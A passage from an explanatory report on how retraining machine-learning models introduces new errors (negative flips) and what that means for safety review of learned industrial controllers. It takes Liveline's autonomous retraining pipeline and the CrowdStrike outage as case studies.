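|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Accuracy has risen from 90 to 92%, yet 30 situations newly fail. The negative flip rate is the share of all cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, which is 3% here. Accuracy hides it because

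change in accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate = 5% − 3% = 2%.

A new version would also score 92% if it fixed 20 old failures and caused none, or if it fixed all 100 old failures and introduced 80 new ones. In the table, more than a third of the new model's mistakes are ones its users have never had to deal with.

### Better scores with new mistakes

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if whatever relied on the old version still works. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to models that advise people. They hired online workers to play a game in which an AI adviser judged whether objects were defective and was right 80% of the time. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents and accepting bad advice cost 16, so a worker who always accepted would break even. Workers made money only by learning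 which objects the adviser got wrong, such as blue squares.

Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised the adviser's accuracy to 85%. Workers did better if the updated adviser made no mistakes that the old one hadn't. If it did, they earned less than they would have with the old adviser, because they had to learn the new one's weaknesses. Plant operators who have learned when to override a controller face much the same problem when the controller is changed.

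The researchers had designed those updates by hand, so they also checked what ordinary retraining does. For three prediction tasks, they trained simple models on 200 examples and then on 5,000. In the worst of the six combinations of model and task, which predicted deaths in hospital, the new model scored better overall but was right on only 40% of the cases that the old one had got right. In the other five, the figure was between 53% and 76%. But a model trained on 200 examples is weak, and many of its correct answers may have been lucky.

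In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), Yan, Xiong and colleagues defined the negative flip rate as the share of all inputs that the old model classifies correctly and the new one gets wrong. They measured it on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one cut the error rate from 30.2% to 25.9%, but the negative flip rate was 4.9%. Doubling the training data produced a similar gain, with a negative flip rate of 4%.

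Retraining can also introduce new errors where another system is most sensitive to them. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, trained a model to read printed and handwritten characters on a small, clean dataset. They then retrained it on five times as much data, in which they had swapped a quarter of the labels between look-alikes such as the letter o and the digit 0. Overall accuracy rose from 64 to 77%, but accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89 to 10%.

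They imagined a company that used the model's output to catch fraudulent receipts bearing names like "Nlke", with an l for the i. If the check fails whenever the model misreads any character, and p₁ to pₙ are its accuracies on the n characters, the chance of failure is

1 − (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ).

For "Nlke" it rose from 55% to 86%. The fraud team had changed nothing, and the update would have passed a release gate based on overall accuracy.

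Scoring each category separately helps only if the evaluators choose the right categories. In another experiment, Srivastava and colleagues corrupted the labels on reviews of comedies in a set of film reviews. At some levels of corruption, the retrained model improved on both positive and negative reviews but got worse on reviews of comedies.

Recent language models show the same pattern. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of freely downloadable models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On 3,000 difficult multiple-choice questions, Qwen3's accuracy was 2.1 percentage points higher than Qwen2.5's, but it got 365 questions (12%) wrong that Qwen2.5 had got right. The paper reports this as 29% because it divides by the number of questions Qwen2.5 got right. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, which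 both versions usually solved, Qwen3 failed only 31 that Qwen2.5 had solved.

The negative flip rate cannot exceed the new model's error rate, so stronger models than these should have lower flip rates. But even a very low rate may matter in a plant. A controller that picks a setpoint every five minutes makes about 2,000 decisions a week, so a negative flip rate of 0.1% would mean about two new errors a week.

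*MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips in language-model updates with smaller performance gains. This is discouraging for routine retraining, where monthly gains are likely to be small.

Being able to predict which cases will flip would help reviewers. Sheng and Lu found that the old model's low confidence predicted flips fairly well on the multiple-choice questions, but little better than guessing on one of their two programming tests. No other signal they tried worked across all tasks and updates.

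### Retraining on the same data

These experiments changed the data or the network, but a model's behaviour can also change when nobody meant to change anything. Training usually starts from random parameter values and takes the examples in a shuffled order, both set by a number called the random seed. Retraining with only a new seed keeps the code, architecture and data the same, so it is about as close as retraining gets to replacement in kind.

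Yan and colleagues compared two 152-layer networks of this sort. Both scored 78.3% on ImageNet, but they differed on 10.4% of the photographs. Because their accuracy was equal, replacing one with the other would introduce new errors on about 5.2% of the photographs. For two 18-layer networks, the figure was 6.4%. It would have been about 21% if their errors had been unrelated, so the two networks made most of their errors on the same photographs.

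Retraining also affects models much simpler than large neural networks. Srivastava and colleagues repeatedly retrained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on the same data to predict credit risk. On average, each retrained version got wrong 5.5% of the cases that the version it was compared with had got right. Most of these cases were borderline, but in some, one of the two models had been highly confident.

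Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, trace this to the many models that fit a dataset almost equally well but make different predictions for individual cases. Each training run produces one of these models. The researchers propose studying the whole set before an update to estimate how many predictions are likely to change.

The size of the effect varies widely between tasks. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) trained the language model RoBERTa-large with five different seeds on each of 13 tasks. The negative flip rate is the average accuracy of two versions minus the share of cases both got right. For yes-or-no questions about a passage, it was 85.1 − 82.4, or 2.6% using the unrounded figures. For choosing the likelier cause or effect of an event, it was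 73.2 − 57.0, or about 16%. Tasks with more training data tended to give more consistent predictions, but the correlation was only about 0.4.

Learned controllers vary between runs too, especially those trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a controller to earn a high score, or reward. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that controllers trained under identical conditions can behave in qualitatively different ways. It argues that this makes safety validation unreliable, because an apparent improvement may come from chance rather than the engineer's modification. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), which studied simulated vehicles trained to earn reward under a safety constraint, warns that identically configured runs can diverge substantially. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which trained models to choose actions or abstain, changing the random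 seed affected one measure of behaviour more than changing the reward did. An engineer who had trained only once with each reward could easily have attributed the seed's effect to the reward.

Some learned models are far more repeatable. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) found that models that predict how physical systems evolve gave broadly consistent results when retrained with different seeds. In one case the typical one-step error was 0.00018 with one seed and 0.00019 with the other. Differences were easier to see when the models predicted many steps ahead. These errors are averages, and individual predictions may have varied more.

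### Why a local change spreads

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by a team of Google engineers led by D. Sculley, describes the underlying problem as the principle that "changing anything changes everything". In an ordinary program, a programmer can often rewrite the rule for one situation without affecting the others, but a trained model uses many of the same parameters in every situation. If its owner adds data, removes a sensor or alters a training setting, the parameters shift together, and outputs can change in situations unrelated to the reason for retraining.

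In the character-reading experiment, accuracy on the capital letter Z fell from 79% to 21%, although the researchers had not mislabelled any Zs. Someone who knew which labels were wrong would have checked the letters o, i and l and the digit 0, and missed the drop for Z.

A small calculation shows how the seed can matter as well. Suppose a steam valve responds to two thermometers at the same point, which read a and b degrees below the target:

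opening = w₁ × a + w₂ × b.

In the training records, the two thermometers always give the same reading, and the best response is 2 percentage points of opening per degree. Any pair of parameters that adds up to 2 therefore fits the records perfectly. Because the readings are identical, standard training corrects both parameters by equal amounts, so the difference between their random starting values remains at the end. One run might give 1.0 and 1.0, and another 1.8 and 0.2.

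No test on past data can distinguish these two versions. But if the first thermometer fails and reads 10 degrees too cold, the first version opens the valve 10 points too far, while the second opens it 18 points too far. A hazard review that found the plant safe with the first version might not hold for the second. Real networks can differ in far more ways that don't affect their results on past data, and many of these differences concern conditions that are rare or missing in that data.

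Comparing the two sets of parameters would reveal the difference in this example, because there are only two parameters and each belongs to a known sensor, but it would not in a large network. If someone reorders a network's internal units and moves their connections with them, nearly every parameter in the file may change while the output stays the same for every input. Changing a single parameter next to the output, however, can shift every setpoint. The amount of change in the file is therefore a poor guide to the change in behaviour.

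Even a perfect description of how the model's behaviour changed would leave out part of the hazard, because the hazard also depends on the plant. The model's parameters don't contain information about how much vapour the condenser can handle.

### Training a model to keep its old successes

Researchers have tried to reduce negative flips by changing the training itself. Training normally minimises a loss, a number that grows with the model's errors. Bansal and colleagues added a second term:

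total loss = L + λ × D.

L is the usual loss, and D is the same loss counted only on examples that the old model got right. A larger λ penalizes new mistakes more heavily. In their tests, a moderate λ improved compatibility while reducing performance only slightly, but higher values reduced performance more.

This penalty does not always work. When Yan and colleagues tried the same weighting on photographs, it reduced the negative flip rate between two 18-layer networks on ImageNet from 6.4% to 5.7%, but increased the rate on a collection of wildlife photographs from 7.8% to 11.1%.

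They had more success with focal distillation. Distillation trains a new model to reproduce an old one's outputs, including its mistakes. The focal version puts extra weight on examples the old model got right, six times the weight of the others in the main experiments. It more than halved the flips between two similar networks on ImageNet with almost no downside, though the downside was larger for bigger updates.

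| Update on ImageNet | Negative flips: ordinary training | Negative flips: focal distillation | New error rate: ordinary training | New error rate: focal distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same 18-layer design, new seed | 6.4% | 2.4% | 30.3% | 30.5% |
| 18 layers to 50 layers | 4.9% | 2.9% | 25.9% | 26.5% |
| 18 to 50 layers, with more data | 3.6% | 2.4% | 23.8% | 27.9% |

With both a larger network and more data, focal distillation gave up about a third of the improvement that was the reason for updating.

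Yan and colleagues got the fewest flips, 1.7%, by averaging the outputs of 16 separately trained networks in both the old version and the new. This did not reduce accuracy, but each prediction needed 16 times the computing, which they considered impractical for large services. The extra computing is less of a problem for a distillation column, where the controller has five minutes to choose a temperature. Averaging can be dangerous for other machines, because if half the networks would steer left around an obstacle and half would steer right, the averaged command would send the machine straight into it.

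Another approach averages the parameters instead of the outputs, setting each one between its old and new values. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) report in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* that this reduced negative flips on classification tasks without lowering the new model's accuracy or adding computation when the model runs.

*Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) tested a similar method on robot arms. A model retrained for one task tended to fail completely in unfamiliar conditions, while the merged version could often recover. The merged version sometimes failed too. In one test, it kept trying to grasp a plate until time ran out.

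None of these methods guarantees a low flip rate. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) starts with a strict limit on negative flips but relaxes it into an ordinary training term, which discourages flips without capping them. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) warns that protecting the categories a model already handles may make it worse at newly added ones.

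The usual flip rate can also miss a loss of robustness. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that small, deliberate changes to an input may fool an updated model on examples where they did not fool the old one.

An owner could instead keep the old model running and send it the cases where the new one seems most likely to regress. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of cases in three updates, and only one update showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. The gains were limited because the old model got some cases wrong that the new one would have got right.

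All these methods assume that the old model's successes are worth preserving, which may be false in a plant whose feedstock has changed. They also generally count every flip equally, whether it wastes a little steam or bursts a vessel. Engineers could give dangerous cases more weight, but they would first have to identify them, which is the purpose of a hazard review.

### From photographs to physical control

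Most of this evidence comes from photographs and text, where each case has a right answer. A controller that chooses 131°C instead of 128°C has not necessarily made a mistake. To count negative flips, a plant would have to define success over a whole episode, for instance keeping the pressure below its limit for four hours after a change of feed. It could then run both versions through the same simulated episodes and give the reviewers a list of those that the old version passes and the new one fails. If 3% of episodes were negative flips, a run of 500 would produce about 15, few enough for engineers to study individually.

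Even if none of 500 randomly chosen episodes newly fails, the true rate of new failures could be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. This limit applies to the plant only if the simulated episodes resemble the plant's future operating conditions.

A controller receives feedback on its own actions, so it can correct a small error at the next step, and this probably removes many differences between two versions. But its actions also determine which conditions it encounters next. A slightly more aggressive version may take the plant into operating conditions that its predecessor never reached and that the test records therefore do not contain.

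Physical tests are also noisy, which makes flips hard to count. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), researchers ran identical copies of a model twice on a real robot arm, with objects in the same positions. The outcome changed in 40 of 120 cases. If half of those changes were from success to failure, a comparison based on one trial each would show about 20 negative flips, even though the models were identical. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a version with a 90% success rate from one with a 70% success rate would take about 60 trials of each.

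The same experiments show why some seed effects are still worth looking for. Results for one type of model varied between seeds no more than chance would explain, but another type, SmolVLA, showed real differences between seeds in whether the arm started moving.

Of these studies, *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a factory setting. The researchers simulated a metal 3D printer whose controller uses a learned model to predict the effects of its actions. When the material's properties drift, software retrains the model on recent data and installs the new version only if a statistical test shows that it predicts better. This reduced violations of the process limits in the simulation. However, the test compares only average prediction error, and the researchers note that few methods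 exist for checking updated models in real time.

A successful update can also make earlier safety work obsolete. *RoboCoEvo* (2026) trained simulated household robots and wrote separate programs to detect their failures and help them recover. As one robot got better at taking a jar out of a cabinet, it more often reached the next step, opening the jar, where it failed in new ways. The programs written for the earlier version no longer covered its failures. A plant that designs alarms or a fallback controller around one model's known weaknesses would have to recheck those safeguards after retraining, even if the new model is better.

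## A factory system that retrains its own controllers

Liveline Technologies, a Michigan company, makes software that controls plastic and rubber production lines for the car industry. Since 2023 it has used a retraining pipeline to replace the models in that software without human intervention. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (Gu, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes how the pipeline determines when to retrain and which new versions to install. All five authors work for Liveline, and their figures come from the company's internal dashboards, which no outsider has audited.

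The lines make long continuous parts, such as the seals around car doors. A turning screw pushes melted material along a heated barrel and out through a shaped opening called a die. Liveline Technologies' *A better way to automate with AI-based industrial controls* describes lines where chemicals injected into the barrel start a reaction in the polymer, and others that cure rubber in gas-fired ovens. Whether OSHA's rule covers such a line depends on which chemicals the site holds and in what amounts. But the lines combine heat, pressure and reacting chemicals, so changes to them are worth reviewing even if the rule doesn't apply.

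### A simulator and a policy for every product

Each product on each line has its own simulator, or digital twin, and its own learned controller, which Gu and colleagues call a control policy. The simulator takes the last 120 time steps of readings such as barrel temperature and screw speed, and predicts the next 30 steps of results such as melt temperature and part dimensions. The controller reads the sensors and chooses setpoints.

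The policy learns by reinforcement learning inside the simulator, because trial and error on the real line would waste material and could damage machines. At each step it receives a reward of

r = −Σ [α × (predicted − target)² + β × v],

where the sum runs over the results that matter for the product, and v is 1 if the predicted value falls outside the product's limits and 0 if it does not. Suppose a seal should be 10.0 mm thick, with limits of 9.8 and 10.2 mm, and that α is 100 and β is 5. A predicted thickness of 10.1 mm costs 1 point. At 10.3 mm the cost is 9 + 5 = 14 points.

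Engineers who know the product choose α and β, and somebody has to choose which results go into the sum. If the pressure behind the die isn't included, a policy could raise that pressure without losing any reward. A hazard review could usefully examine the list of results in the sum, which probably changes far less often than the models' parameters.

### From sensor records to a new controller

A scheduling program called the Conductor checks each plant's models once a week. It starts a retraining cycle if performance has fallen below a threshold set for that plant, if the equipment has changed, or if enough new data has accumulated. It also tests whether recent sensor readings still have the same statistical distribution as the training data.

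| Stage | What the software does | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data | Collects sensor records, removes outliers and keeps some production runs for testing | Rejects the data package, as it does with 8–12% of them |
| 2. Simulator training | Trains several simulators with different network designs | |
| 3. Simulator test | Scores them on the test runs and keeps the best | Tries once more with different data, then hands over to the fallback controller |
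| 4. Policy training | Trains several policies in the winning simulator, using different learning methods | |
| 5. Policy test | Scores the policies and keeps the best | Hands over to the fallback controller |
| 6. Deployment | Installs the winner on a computer at the line | The fallback controller is still running |
| 7. Monitoring | Looks for drift and starts the next cycle | |

Training takes one to two hours for each model. If only the policy has deteriorated, the software can retrain it in the existing simulator, but a new simulator always requires a new policy.

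Equipment or process changes set off 68% of the cycles, and falling performance set off the other 32%. Swapping a worn die for an identical one is a replacement in kind and would need no management-of-change review, but it can lead to a new controller within days. A new batch of raw material can alter the process abruptly, and because the schedule is weekly, the line may then run for days on a model fitted to the old batch. Gu and colleagues list faster detection of such changes as future work.

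The fallback controller is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard industrial design. It sets its output from three quantities: the present error e, the error accumulated over time, and the rate at which the error is changing:

output = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃ de/dt.

An engineer can inspect and test the fallback controller's three constants in the traditional way. The controller runs alongside the policy all the time and takes over if the policy is unavailable, if it outputs a setpoint outside the permitted range, or if an operator overrides it. The controller has taken over while the software was swapping models, and once in an early deployment when the policy's setpoints went beyond what operators were comfortable with. Production continued each time.

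None of those triggers would catch a policy whose setpoints are each within range but dangerous in combination. For example, a high barrel temperature combined with a very slow screw is dangerous because the polymer stays in the heat for longer. Someone also has to keep checking that the three constants suit the plant as it ages.

### Scoring the candidates

Simulators compete on a score in which lower is better:

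simulator score = 0.5 × (1 − ρ) + 0.3 × E + 0.2 × (1 − D).

Here ρ is a rank correlation, which equals 1 when the predicted and real values always rise and fall together. E is the typical error size, based on the median. D is how often the simulator correctly predicts whether a result will go up or down. Across three plants, ρ, E and D averaged 0.72, 0.05 and 0.78, which gives a score of 0.14 + 0.015 + 0.044, or about 0.20.

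Gu and colleagues use the median because faulty sensor readings cannot easily distort it. But it is just as insensitive to large errors that are real. If the worst tenth of a simulator's errors became ten times larger, E would not change. The first stage has already discarded outliers, and it accepts a data package even if only 20% of the samples remain. These choices are reasonable for predicting ordinary production, but a hazard review is mostly about the rare conditions they tend to exclude.

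A constant bias also adds little to the score. Suppose a simulator tracks every rise and fall perfectly but always predicts a melt temperature too low by a tenth of the normal range. If E is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, as the reported values suggest, the simulator's score is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, far better than the average of 0.20. Rejecting it would require a separate limit on E.

Policies compete on a second score, in which higher is better:

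policy score = 0.3 × R + 0.2 × C − 0.5 × |Δ|.

R is the reward. C is process capability, a standard measure of how well a process stays within its limits. It is the distance from the average to the nearer limit, divided by three standard deviations. Δ is the average difference between the policy's suggested setpoints and those in the production records. Gu and colleagues call this part of the formula the operator-trust term.

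Suppose two policies have the same reward. The first has a capability of 3.4 and a Δ of 0.05, and the second has a capability of 3.8 and a Δ of 0.30. Without the reward, their scores are 0.68 − 0.025 = 0.655 and 0.76 − 0.15 = 0.61, so the first policy wins because it is more familiar, even though it is less stable. The winner must then beat the model already in use on aggregate measures and meet fixed minimum standards. An aggregate comparison can hide negative flips.

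Average capability was 2.63 without active control, 3.05 with the PID controller and between 3.37 and 3.81 with the learned policies. The learned policies were therefore 28–45% better than no control, but only 10–25% better than the PID fallback. Even without active control, the nearest limit was almost eight standard deviations from the average, so the gain is more in product consistency than in safety. Better control also makes the next simulator harder to train, because the records contain less information about conditions near the limits. For a centred, bell-shaped process, the middle half of the measurements would cover about 9% of the permitted range at a capability of 2.63 and 6% at 3.81.

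The policy test has a more basic problem, which is that a production record only shows what happened with the setpoints the line used. A new policy would have chosen different ones, so the test has to predict its reward and capability, presumably with the simulator used to train it. An error in the simulator can then make a bad policy look good in both training and testing. *Automated and Systematic Digital Twins Testing for Industrial Processes* (2023) warns that a policy will perform badly on real data if its simulator differs greatly from the plant.

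*Reinforcement Twinning with Twin-Guided Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (2026) also tests policies in an imperfect simulator, then uses data from each physical run to correct the simulator and the policy. Liveline's cycle does much the same with production data. But Gu and colleagues describe no trial on the production line after the policy test and before installation, so a new policy may get its first physical test during ordinary production.

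### Fifty or five hundred changes a quarter

Liveline manages over 200 pairs of models on 10 production lines. The Conductor averages 3.2 retraining cycles "per product per quarter", and 78% of retrained models pass their tests. It is unclear whether "product" here means each pair or each product, however many lines make it. The Conductor checks every product on every line separately, which favours the first reading. In that case the number of new models going into use each quarter is

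200 × 3.2 × 0.78 ≈ 500.

On the second reading, the paper's own example of a plant with 20 products would install

20 × 3.2 × 0.78 ≈ 50.

Both estimates would fall by about a fifth if 78% is the pass rate for each test, because a new pair has to pass two.

The table also shows the workload for a review panel that spends two hours on each new model. Two hours is an assumption, and it is short for a hazard review.

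| | Counting pairs (200) | Counting products (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining cycles a quarter | 640 | 64 |
| New models in use a quarter | 500 | 50 |
| New models a week | 38 | 4 |
| Panel hours a week | 77 | 8 |

One panel meeting one day a week could handle the lower figure, but the higher figure would need two full-time panels.

Tew, Waugh and colleagues (2014), in *Keys to Avoid Making A Dog’s Breakfast Out of Your MOC System*, report that the Irving Oil refinery in New Brunswick, Canada, generated about 500 management-of-change requests a quarter, which was typical for its size. Irving spread the work over reviewers from 28 disciplines, but a few experts still had to review most of the changes, which led to backlogs and "rubber stamping". Some managers approved changes that reviewers had rated as intolerable risks, and staff made some changes before anyone had approved them. Reviewing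 500 retrained controllers a quarter would probably be harder, because nearly all of them would go to the same few people who understand both the process and the models.

Process safety specialists disagree about how to review large numbers of changes. AIChE maintains that small changes need the same basic review as large ones, by someone from every discipline affected, and that one purpose of management of change is to slow things down. Clarke has seen companies create huge backlogs by requiring a HAZOP for every change, after which small changes went through with no scrutiny. For retraining, Clarke's warning seems more relevant. An engineer asked to approve eight nearly identical models every working day would soon stop reading the test results. But Clarke objects to using the wrong kind of review, and would still want somebody to decide which kind each change needs.

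### The pipeline compared with management of change

The pipeline is better than many human systems at preventing skipped steps. Irving's software let staff move a request forward without an action plan or the right reviewers, and the company was changing it to prevent this. Liveline's software doesn't train a policy until a simulator has passed its test, and it doesn't install a policy that fails a test of its own. These tests reject more than a fifth of the retrained models, so they are more than a formality, but the rejection rate doesn't show whether the rejected models were dangerous or the accepted ones safe.

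As with any pipeline, changes to the plant are harder to detect than new versions of the model. The Conductor can respond to new tooling only if someone records it or the sensor readings change. According to Clarke, purchasing departments often approve new feedstock for refineries without consulting the engineers there, and such changes would be just as hard for a pipeline to detect.

Nobody appears to authorise individual model versions. Gu and colleagues write that the whole cycle has to run "without human intervention", which nearly rules out a signature on each one. Whoever sets a plant's thresholds decides which models go into use, but Gu and colleagues do not name a person or role with that responsibility. AIChE describes the main product of management of change as a properly reviewed and authorised request. A manager could provide one for the whole pipeline by signing for its thresholds,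 reward and setpoint limits, and signing again whenever someone changes them. The thresholds do change, because Liveline calibrates them for each plant and reviews those for accepting data as product specifications evolve.

The paper also does not mention a hazard review, either of individual versions or of the system when a plant first installs it. The omission is weak evidence that none takes place, because this is a short conference paper on machine learning and it leaves out safeguards that the company describes elsewhere. Liveline Technologies' *Product Suite*, for example, offers plant experts a way to constrain the AI with simple rules. One HAZOP on such limits could cover hundreds of retrainings.

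Liveline's own history suggests that people could spot causes that the automatic tests would miss. In a 2021 interview with MIT Sloan Management Review, Chris Couch, the company's chief executive and an author of the paper, described a trial in which the simulator kept missing variations in the product. A process engineer with no training in machine learning watched the line and suspected that one raw material was sensitive to heat and humidity on its way to the plant. The team put data loggers on the pallets, and the predictions improved. Trying more network designs would not have helped, because the original data did not include the material's exposure to heat and humidity.

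Couch also said that operators can see the system's decisions, switch it off, or bias it if parts are coming out slightly too thick or thin. But neither the interview nor the paper mentions telling them when a new version takes over. Tew and colleagues single out programming changes as a risk here, because these take effect as soon as someone makes them. They recommend a special pre-startup review so that the staff on shift know exactly when the change happens. An automatic message whenever a new version takes over would do part of this with little effort. An operator who had been biasing the old version to correct a fault would then know to check whether the new one still needs the bias.

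Liveline's records are harder to judge because the paper does not explain how long it keeps old models or test results. It does keep an inventory of the models for each product and line, and packages the data for each training run. In *Concept for a Technical Infrastructure for Management of Predictive Models*, Bachinger and Kronberger (2021) set a demanding standard for industrial models. They would store every version with the data and settings that produced it, so that engineers could reproduce the training, and would test new models on older data as well as recent data. An investigator could then work out which model was running on the day of an accident and why it had replaced the previous one.

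The inventory may not establish which model was running. In *Liveline Technologies*, an article on Amazon's cloud-computing blog, Parvizi, Brehm and De report that the pipeline sends models to computers at the plant, which can keep using stored models for several days if the network fails. The inventory could then show a new version while the line still runs the old one, so the computer at the line needs to keep its own log.

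Written safety documents would also go out of date quickly. OSHA's *Detailed MOC Guidelines* call for updated safety information before a change goes into operation, and suggest a limit of perhaps 90 days for anything unfinished. At 3.2 cycles a quarter, Liveline retrains a model about every four weeks, so a description of one version's behaviour could be two or three versions out of date before its deadline. Documents that describe the limits on all versions would stay accurate for longer.

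### Staying close to the operators' habits

The operator-trust term is the most original part of the design and accounts for half the weight in the policy score. Gu and colleagues introduced it because even an excellent policy is useless if operators keep overriding it. The term may also make the policy test more reliable, because it favors policies that stay close to recorded setpoints, where the simulator is backed by real data.

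There is little evidence that the term is needed. Liveline switched it off during a six-month evaluation at one plant and reports that operators overrode 23% of the policies, even though these had met every other standard. The evaluation involved only 15 policies, and 23% of 15 is not a whole number, since three would be 20% and four would be 27%. With so few policies, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 50%. Gu and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and expect the size of the effect to vary between plants. They don't report an override rate for policies selected with the term switched on.

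The printed formula also has a weakness because it averages the differences before removing their sign. If a policy sets the barrel 10°C hotter than the records for half the time and 10°C cooler for the other half, the average difference is zero and there is no penalty. Averaging the absolute differences would give 10°C. Liveline's software may do this even though the printed formula does not.

Operators can have bad habits, so familiar setpoints are not necessarily safe, and the term penalises an improvement as heavily as a mistake of the same size. The term also makes a new version harder to notice, so operators have less to relearn but are less likely to catch a gradual change.

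Such a change could build up if the recorded setpoints come from runs under an earlier policy. The paper does not specify who or what chose them, but there is reason to suspect an earlier policy did. Liveline Technologies had controllers in its lead customer's plants from late 2021, and the company reports runs of more than 12 hours without operator intervention. Recent records from those lines must consist largely of setpoints that a policy chose.

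If so, the trust term compares each policy with its predecessor. The penalty depends on the latest step, |aₙ − aₙ₋₁|, where aₙ is the average barrel temperature under version n. It does not depend on |aₙ − a₀|, the total distance from what people originally did. Liveline replaces each model about ten times a year, so small steps could add up, as in the distillation-column example.

This would require a steady push in one direction, which could come from a biased simulator. The product limits and the operators' corrections would counteract that push. Some drift may be right, because a worn die can need different settings from a new one. A plant could check for drift by also comparing each new policy with a fixed set of records from when people ran the line.

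Those records may be hard to get. At Liveline's final pilot plant, the team planned to alternate four hours with the controller on and four hours with it off. When Couch arrived a few weeks later to review the results, there was no data with the controller off because the staff had refused to switch it off.

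## Why updates skip review: the CrowdStrike outage and studies of machine-learning teams

Liveline designed its pipeline to run without anyone approving each version. An update can also miss review because of how a company classifies it. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a small file that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike had a careful release process for program code, but it classed this file as content and sent it to every customer at once.

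The file did not contain a retrained model, but a model's parameters are also a data file that an unchanged program reads, so a company could easily put them in the same category.

### Twenty values for twenty-one fields

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each computer to watch for signs of attack. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a serious error stops the whole machine. Between sensor releases, CrowdStrike sends new detection rules in data files.

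CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of rule introduced in a February 2024 sensor release. A definition file let each rule of this type set conditions on 21 values, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

The mismatch stayed hidden because every early rule and all 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. CrowdStrike released one rule of the new type in March and three in April, and all four worked. Like the two quiet months at Flixborough, these releases showed only that the system could handle the conditions it had met so far.

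One of the rules sent out on 19 July set a specific condition in the 21st field. A program called the Content Validator checked the file before release, but it relied on the definition and was written to expect 21 values from the sensor. On customers' machines, the sensor tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, read invalid memory past the end of the list, and crashed Windows. The file met its written specification, so an exemption like the one for replacements in kind could have let it through too.

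CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This did not help machines that kept crashing before they could download the corrected version, and staff had to start many of them by hand and delete the faulty file. About 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July.

### Content and code

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) describes two separate routes by which updates reached customers before the outage.

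| | Sensor releases | Detection rules |
|---|---|---|
| What they contained | Program code, rule definitions and machine-learning models | Data files for the sensor to read |
| Tests | Automated and manual | Automatic validator, plus a stress test for each new type of rule |
| Who received them first | CrowdStrike's own staff, then early adopters | All customers at once |
| Customer's choice | Latest version, or one or two versions behind | No choice of version |

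A cautious customer could therefore run an older sensor and still receive the faulty file within minutes. If that sensor had the February code, the machine could crash.

CrowdStrike used the faster route because attackers keep changing their methods. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress, shares updates*, the company sent out 10 to 12 content updates every day. The company says it released the July rules because the type had passed its stress test in March, the earlier rules had worked, and it trusted the validator. Its root-cause report says the rules are "configuration data" and "not code or a kernel driver". That is accurate, but the data determined which memory the kernel code tried to read.

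Releasing the file to a few machines first would almost certainly have limited the damage, because the fault appeared so quickly. This safeguard would be weaker against many faults in learned models. If a controller makes 2,000 decisions a week and a new version gets one in every 10,000 badly wrong, a trial on one production line would take five weeks on average to reveal the problem.

CrowdStrike released 10 to 12 content updates a day, or about 4,000 a year, so a hazard review of each one would have been impossible. But a single HAZOP of the code that reads the files could have covered them all, if the review team had asked what the sensor does when it has fewer values than a rule expects. After the outage, CrowdStrike added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list of values. Like the limiter on a learned controller, this check protects the machine whatever the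 next file contains.

CrowdStrike also began releasing content in stages, let customers choose when and where to install it, and offered them release notes. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told Congress in September 2024 that "we are now treating the content updates as code", as CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec* reports.

CrowdStrike already treated its machine-learning models like code. They shipped with the sensor and went through the same tests, staged release and customer choice as the sensor's code, so CrowdStrike could not update them from the cloud between sensor releases. A company can handle model parameters this way even though they may look like configuration data.

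### How machine-learning teams release new versions

Evidence on ordinary practice comes mostly from interviews and surveys of people who build models for businesses, few of whom work with dangerous machinery. The most detailed account, now several years old, is *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022), which is based on interviews with 18 engineers in 2021 and 2022. The engineers were recruited through professional contacts and online forums, and worked on products such as chatbots, advertising, banking software and autonomous vehicles.

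The engineers' retraining schedules ranged from hourly to every few months, and none of them reported a scientific method for choosing one. One team started a new training run whenever the last one finished. Another retrained every day to avoid worrying about the model going stale.

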